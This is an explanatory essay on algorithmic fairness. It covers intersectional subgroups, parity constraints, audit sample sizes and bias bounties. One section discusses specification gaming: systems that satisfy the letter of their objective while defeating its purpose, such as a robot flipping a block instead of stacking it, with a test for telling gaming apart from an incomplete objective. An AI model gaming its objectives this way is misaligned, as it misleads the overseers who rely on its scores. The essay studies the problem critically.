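*AfriGuard* (2026) compared models' ability to classify unsafe content in English and African languages, and found that models that did better in English often had a larger gap between the two. Because the comparison is between different models rather than stages in the training of one, it doesn't show that work on English safety widens the gap. A model adapted to African languages had almost no gap, scoring 58% in English and 55% in the African languages on a standard measure of classification accuracy.

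An average over models can also hide differences between them. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint test of two AI agents, found that the agents looked safer in English overall, but only one of them showed that pattern. It also found that language models are less reliable than people at judging whether an agent behaved safely. If a model judge makes more mistakes in some languages than in others, those mistakes may account for part of an apparent safety gap.

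### When the gaming label fits

All these systems can score well while producing a bad result in a cell that the objective does not list. Whether this counts as specification gaming is debatable.

On one view, a training algorithm that meets a parity rule by sacrificing an unlisted subgroup is clearly gaming its specification. It satisfies the letter of its objective but defeats the purpose, like the robot that flipped a block instead of stacking it. The definition of specification gaming by Krakovna and colleagues does not mention malice or even pressure, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that a system that games a reward is often optimizing it exactly as written.

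The opposing view is that the objective merely left the outcome undetermined. Many models satisfy the same averages, and training happened to produce one that performs badly in one cell. On this view, "gaming" is misleading because it implies that the bad outcome helped the score, when a better outcome might have scored just as well.

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) cites a related but stricter definition by Skalse and colleagues, who call a stand-in objective "unhackable" if improving it can never make the true objective worse. Nearly every objective based on a few averages fails this standard, because a change could improve the averages while harming an unlisted group. Failing the standard shows that an objective is open to gaming, but it doesn't show that any system has gamed it.

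*Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) treats merging distinct complaints into one training signal as a separate failure. That description may fit an averaged safety score better than "gaming" does, because the system cannot tell from the signal which kind of harm caused a low score.

A practical test is whether the hidden gap grows as pressure on the listed measures grows. If it does, the objective favors the bad outcome, and more optimization will make it worse. If the gap stays the same, the objective is incomplete but probably not the cause. In the earlier four-cell example, the variance that race and sex could not separately explain rose from 0.0625 to 0.25 when the developer imposed parity, so by this test the objective favored the bad outcome.

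The test needs several levels of pressure, evidence that the listed measures improved, and results on fresh data. A gap can also grow because the intervention made the model worse overall, which researchers can check by applying the same pressure with the missing groups added to the list. *MIFair* (2026) listed the intersections, and their gaps shrank toward zero as the fairness penalty increased.

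Speicher and colleagues come closest to meeting the test. Using the data on criminal defendants, they trained a series of models under increasingly strict limits on the racial gap in how often people who would not reoffend were wrongly rated high risk. As the gap between white and nonwhite defendants shrank, inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily, and overall unfairness also rose over part of the range. However, they measured inequality between individuals, so the result does not show that any recognizable subgroup was made worse off.

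Kearns and colleagues, however, studied four datasets and found that tightening the marginal constraints reduced the worst subgroup violation on three of them.

Most other studies compare only two levels of pressure, before and after an intervention. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three language models to avoid gender stereotypes, then tested them on nine attributes from the BBQ benchmark. Average accuracy rose in all three models. But on questions where the right answer was that there was not enough information, accuracy on physical appearance fell significantly in all three, even though the average for such questions rose. This meets part of the test, but measuring the models at several points during training would show whether the decline continued.

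Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, tested 11 methods that improve fairness for one attribute. Fairness on another attribute fell in 57.5% of cases on average, and the fall was large and statistically significant in 29.1% of cases. The second figure is more informative because, if the methods had no effect on the other attribute, chance alone would produce a fall about half the time. The choice of method also matters, since *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) found five methods with side effects of no more than 5%.

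The largest set of results on language models does not meet the test. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, ran 160 experiments on ten models, each aimed at stereotypes about gender, race, religion or profession. Their score rewarded both low bias and the ability to tell sensible sentences from irrelevant ones. The score worsened significantly in 31.5% of the evaluations on untargeted attributes, but improved significantly on the targeted attribute only 20.6% of the time. When the targeted score does not improve, worse scores elsewhere look more like general damage to the model than a trade-off.

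The Chicago school results partly meet the test, because pupils near the pass mark gained after the targets took effect and the weakest did not. The chest-drain case does not meet it, because nobody varied the pressure. Researchers could do so by comparing the two AUCs at successive stages of training. The evidence supports the gaming label for some constructed examples and a few measured cases. For most of the failures in this section, it is more accurate to call the objective incomplete.

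The test can miss gaming because an acceptance rate that is already zero cannot fall further, however strong the pressure. Experiments with a known flaw in the objective would help. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) builds a gap between the stated and true objectives into a simulated cleaning task, so researchers can measure its effect exactly. They could similarly create a dataset with a hidden subgroup and gradually increase the pressure on the listed groups.

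### Where the analogy fails

In the standard cases of specification gaming, the designer could have written a better objective. For example, the robot's designers could have rewarded stacking directly. Fairness gerrymandering differs from these cases when nobody could have defined the right groups from the available data.

A radiologist could have labeled chest drains before training began because they are visible in an X-ray, but other causes of error are not visible. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) studies failures caused by properties of the image signal that hospital records do not contain. Clustering a model's internal representations may not reveal these failures, because training tends to make the model discard such details. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) similarly argues that the attributes developers have on file often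 do not match the ways a system fails.

Sometimes the relevant groups do not yet exist when an objective is written. Gourabathina and colleagues note that during the COVID-19 pandemic, the patient groups that mattered changed with new variants, vaccination and earlier infections. A hospital that trained a model in early 2020 presumably intended it to work for every patient, so a later failure among vaccinated patients would defeat that purpose. But no list of groups written at the time could have included them. The hospital would need to keep checking the model's errors and retrain it, since rewording the original objective would not have helped.

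## Which subgroups should count

Any objective defined over groups needs a limited list of groups because every imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassified, as Kearns and colleagues concede. Even a fair lottery would be judged unfair if every set of people counted as a group. If a coin flip decides each of 1,000 applications, the 500 or so people who lose form a group with an acceptance rate of 0%. Kearns and colleagues call this "overfitting" a fairness constraint, by analogy with a model that fits the noise in its training data. A sensible list therefore leaves out groups that someone can define only after seeing the decisions. People agree much less about what else to leave out.

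### Four places to draw the line

One option is to use the legally protected categories, which legislators chose in public, employers know in advance, and courts can enforce. Youjin Kong (2022) replies in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* that the law lags behind. Protection for sexual orientation and gender identity is fairly recent, so a developer who followed the legal list a generation ago would have ignored both. The list also does not settle which combinations count, and American courts have disagreed about that. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives a modest European example in which three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities produce 2,592 subgroups, even without age.

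Kearns and colleagues would protect every group that a simple rule over protected attributes can define, because a dataset of reasonable size is enough to check all such groups at once. But a simple description doesn't show that a group is morally important, and this approach gives married white men in their forties the same standing as Black women over 40. It also needs clear categories, but Buyl and De Bie point out that disability takes many forms and that people report their ethnicity differently at different times and places. The auditor also sees only protected attributes, so a lender could treat people badly because of their shopping habits without the audit identifying them as a group.

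Hébert-Johnson and colleagues go further and include any group that a limited computation can identify from the data, whether or not its members share a protected trait. This is appealing because a developer can hardly correct errors that no feasible procedure could find. However, a computation can identify groups only from what someone chose to record. Kong discusses an account by Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary scholar, of going through airport body scanners. The operator must select "male" or "female", and either choice tends to trigger an alarm for Costanza-Chock. Since the system has no nonbinary category, nobody can use its records to compare the false alarm rate for nonbinary travelers with the rate for others.

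The fourth option, individual fairness, avoids groups. Dwork and colleagues require that similar people have similar chances. For a yes-or-no decision, the difference between two people's chances of acceptance may not exceed the agreed distance between them, which ranges from 0 to 1. If an exam is marked out of 100 and each mark counts as a distance of 0.01, a candidate's chance may rise by at most one percentage point per mark. An ordinary pass mark breaks this rule, because a single mark can raise the chance from 0% to 100%. A system that follows the rule has to hold a lottery among borderline candidates.

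Individual fairness protects a Black woman without anyone having to list Black women as a group, but it is hard to choose the scale for measuring similarity. If the scale is an exam score that understates Black women's ability, the system will consistently underrate them. Buyl and De Bie's objection that an unbiased measure of similarity is as hard to build as a fair classifier applies here too. Another version of individual fairness, by Joseph and colleagues (2016), forbids favoring a less qualified person over a more qualified one. Kearns and colleagues note that this amounts to equal error rates across groups of one person each, and that achieving it requires assumptions about how qualifications depend on the data.

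### Kong's dilemma

Kong argues that researchers who seek equal rates across ever finer groups face a dilemma. If they include every relevant attribute, they must keep splitting groups until only individuals are left. Thirty yes-or-no attributes give more than a billion combinations, about three for every person in the United States. If they stop earlier, they must choose which groups to leave out, and Kong regards an arbitrary choice as another case of fairness gerrymandering.

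One of Kong's examples is a hiring algorithm that learns from a company's past employees. Asian men with work visas and degrees from East Coast universities did well there, while Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees did not. The algorithm therefore prefers the first group. Kong asks whether the second group needs protection or whether its poor record is a coincidence, and points out that the attributes alone are not enough to tell.

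Kearns and colleagues would count only groups large enough to measure. Kong objects that some groups are small in the data because of the discrimination they face, so this rule could exclude the people who most need protection. Kong sees the choice of relevant groups as a political question that statistics cannot settle.

The dilemma is real, but not every stopping point is arbitrary. An auditor can give reasons for including a group, such as a history of exclusion or a gap that persists among new applicants. In Kong's example, those reasons would support including Asian women, who were hardly ever promoted, more readily than men with West Coast degrees. Some incomplete lists are also better than others. Checking the four combinations of race and sex misses some harm, but it would catch the classifier in Example 1.1.

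Kong's deeper objection is that intersectionality is about how racism, sexism and other forms of oppression work together, as in Crenshaw's analysis of discrimination against Black women, not about combinations of attributes. Kong traces face classifiers' errors on Black women to datasets with few images of them, and traces those datasets to the assumptions of the people who collected the images and to the lack of Black women on development teams. Equalizing error rates would leave these causes in place. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (2023) builds on Kong's observation that papers on AI fairness often treat subgroup fairness as the whole of intersectionality.

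Researchers who use subgroup measures can reply that a measurement can be useful without explaining the problem. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* describes intersectionality as an analysis of interlocking systems of power, and offers its measures as one way to apply that analysis to AI. The face classifier audits also support this reply, since error rates for darker-skinned women fell sharply after researchers published the audits. But the audits support Kong too, because two of the repaired products still did worst on darker-skinned women when estimating age, as one might expect if the companies had reduced the measured error rates without addressing their causes.

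Kong also denies that equal rates are always fair. Suppose 30 white men and three Black women apply to a graduate program in philosophy. Equal admission rates of one third would admit ten white men and one Black woman. Kong argues that a higher rate for Black women could be fairer, given that Black people earned only 1.1% of philosophy PhDs in a 2018 survey but made up 13.4% of the US population. Kong's objection is to the target of equal rates more than to the choice of groups, since a program that adopted Kong's proposal would still have to count Black women separately.

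### When groups differ in risk

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, reject parity for a different reason. When groups differ in underlying risk, an accurate system that applies the same standard to everyone will usually have different error rates in each group. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. An auditor who sees only the error rates could mistake the difference for discrimination.

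The clinic in the first section has this problem. It double-books every patient with a 60% chance of missing an appointment, and its false positive rate is 33% in group A and 14% in group B. To raise group B's rate to 33%, the clinic would have to double-book about 17 more patients from that group, each with only a 20% chance of missing the appointment, and this would not help anyone in group A. To lower group A's rate to 14%, it would have to stop double-booking about 29 of the 50 high-risk patients in group A, while still double-booking every patient in group B with the same risk.

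Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and treat similarly risky people similarly. This is close to individual fairness, with estimated risk as the measure of similarity. It also suggests a different test for which groups should count, which is whether taking account of a group makes the risk estimates more accurate. For example, a woman usually poses a lower risk of future violence than a man with a comparable record, so a score that ignores sex can overstate women's risk. Some places, including Wisconsin, use separate risk tools for women.

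The argument depends on the quality of the estimates, as Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge. If the police arrest Black people more often for the same minor drug offenses, a model that predicts arrests will overstate their risk. Predicting arrests for violent crime may reduce this problem but does not remove it. Estimates can also be too coarse, like the neighborhood scores described earlier, which led a lender to reject reliable borrowers. Comparing acceptance rates does not rely on recorded outcomes and can reveal that one group is losing out, although it cannot show why. Corbett-Davies and Goel also accept that a single standard is sometimes wrong, for instance when a diverse student body benefits everyone.

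### How many people a gap needs

Himmelreich and colleagues argue mainly that a rate measured in a very small group provides little evidence. In a group of one, for example, a model's accuracy can only be 0% or 100%.

A standard calculation gives the minimum group size. If the true rate is near 50%, the measured rate in a group of n people has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. An auditor who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gap needs the gap to be about 2.8 standard errors. The group must therefore have about 2/gap² members, or 200 for a gap of ten percentage points.

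Testing many groups requires more people because the auditor must use a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms. If the auditor divides the 5% false-alarm rate equally among 2,592 subgroups, the gap must be about 5.1 standard errors.

| Gap from the overall rate | Members needed, one planned test | Members needed, testing 2,592 subgroups | Members needed to compare missed diagnoses, one planned test |
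|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 50 | 160 | 500 |
| 10 points | 200 | 650 | 2,000 |
| 5 points | 800 | 2,600 | 8,000 |
| 2 points | 5,000 | 16,000 | 50,000 |

Only patients with the disease can have a missed diagnosis, so the last column assumes that 10% of the group has it. All the figures treat the overall rate as known. Comparing two small groups of equal size with each other takes about twice as many people in each.

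With 40 Black women among its applicants, an employer could reliably detect only gaps of about 22 points or more, so a finding of no significant gaps can be misleading. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tested an audit procedure on synthetic patient records with 15 attributes, such as income and housing. The attributes with the largest gaps did not always have the most significant results. The rank correlation between gap size and significance was 0.56, but it rose to 0.78 when the researchers divided each gap by the smallest gap the audit could have detected for that attribute.

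The auditor also has to decide what to conclude when the evidence is weak. Himmelreich and colleagues describe an optimist, who presumes a model is fair until the data show otherwise, and a pessimist, who presumes the opposite. Suppose the standard is 70% accuracy, and a model is right for 12 of the 20 people in a group. The 90% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 78%, so the optimist passes the model and the pessimist fails it. With 1,000 people and the same measured accuracy, both would fail it.

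The optimist's rule can reward a developer for not collecting data, while the pessimist's rule can be impossible to satisfy. If a model's measured accuracy is 80% in every subgroup, the pessimist needs about 43 people in each subgroup to certify that its true accuracy there is at least 70%. With 2,592 subgroups, the audit needs more than 110,000 people, even if they are spread evenly and the auditor doesn't correct for multiple tests.

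Both rules require good enough results for each group but do not require equal results, so a developer cannot improve its score by making the model worse for a better-off group. But someone has to choose what counts as good enough, and a model that is 71% accurate for Black women and 99% accurate for everyone else could pass.

Himmelreich and colleagues also criticize Kearns and colleagues for weighting each gap by the size of the group, which sets a lower standard for minorities. They add that the weighting discourages data collection. Suppose a model is 85% accurate overall but only 15% accurate in a group that makes up 1% of the records. The weighted violation is 0.007, which is below a limit of 0.01. If the developer collects more data and the group grows to 2% of the records, the same model's violation rises to about 0.014 and exceeds the limit.

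An auditor who knows a group's share of the population can solve the data collection problem by using that share as the group's weight, as the definition does, regardless of the sample's makeup. Collecting more records from a minority would then make the estimate more precise without changing the weight.

### Paying outsiders to find groups

A developer can also let other people propose the groups. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) adapts the "bug bounties" that software companies pay to outsiders who find security flaws, applying the idea to prediction errors. A participant submits a rule that identifies a subgroup, together with a model that makes fewer errors on it. The system checks the improvement on held-out data and, if it is large enough, uses the new model for that subgroup and keeps the old one for everyone else.

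For example, suppose a model has an error rate of 20% overall and 40% for older women, who make up 10% of cases. A participant submits a model with an error rate of 25% for older women. Using it for that group lowers the overall error rate to 18.5% and changes no one else's predictions. If someone later submits a model for all older people that works less well for older women, the system can go back to using the earlier model for them.

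The requirement to submit a better model excludes groups formed only because the classifier got their members wrong. A participant could list those people, but the list would not predict who the classifier will get wrong in new data. The requirement also excludes groups for whom nobody can build a better model, such as people in blurry photographs.

Each accepted repair must lower the overall error by a minimum amount, which limits both the number of repairs and the total payout. If the minimum is half a percentage point, there can be at most 200 repairs. However, the guarantees require a lot of data. With 1,000 submissions and a minimum reduction of five percentage points, the formula requires more than 800,000 held-out records.

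Globus-Harris and colleagues tested the system on US census data, introducing 11 groups one at a time. The groups it had already repaired kept their improvements. But the system protects only groups that someone has already submitted. In a task that predicted income in Oregon, nobody had yet submitted Native Americans as a group, and the error for them rose significantly after repairs for young and middle-aged people.

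They also ran a trial with 83 students in 36 teams at the University of Pennsylvania. The most successful teams explored the data themselves and also used automated searches, and they did better than teams that used automated searches alone. One of the best teams made 15 accepted repairs and reduced overall error from 28.0% to 16.7%. Its first two repairs, for men and for women, accounted for 97% of the reduction, which suggests the starting model was weak for everyone. Later repairs covered much smaller groups, such as people over 30 who worked without pay in a family business. Some of these smaller gains may be noise, because the trial left out the safeguards against overfitting to the held-out data.

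A bounty lets participants choose the groups, but the developer still chooses the data, the features and the definition of an error. Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot correct for unrepresentative data or missing features, though a group whose error nobody can reduce may suggest that the developer needs better data. The system also cannot help a group that an accurate model treats badly. In the earlier lending example, the repaired scores were exactly right for all four combinations of race and sex, and the lender still rejected every Black woman. No participant could win a bounty for reporting this, because no other rule based on race and sex makes fewer errors.

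The proposed payments also favor large groups, because they depend on group size multiplied by the improvement. A 20-point improvement for 1% of people earns the same as a one-point improvement for 20%. Judges in Twitter's 2021 contest, the first public bias bounty, also gave higher scores to harms that affected more people, according to *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025). The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, objected that this scoring discouraged participants from looking for harm to small groups such as transgender people.

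Kucenko and colleagues searched for bias bounties in late 2024 and found five, all run by US organizations. Twitter was the only company that had held one for its own AI tool. It offered $7,000 in prizes for finding problems in an image-cropping program that it had already partly withdrawn. The US Defense Department offered $24,000 for finding biases in a language model. The winner found that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men.

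Four of the five programs were open to the public, but most of the winners had technical backgrounds. The people most likely to notice a problem may therefore be unable to submit it in a form that wins. Kucenko and colleagues also describe a workshop on queer people's views of bounties, where one concern was that taking part could force people to reveal their sexuality or gender identity. The workshop's organizers argued that bounties cannot be effective unless the affected communities own them. A community that ran its own bounty could pay more for problems that affect small groups, but it would still need access to the company's model and data.
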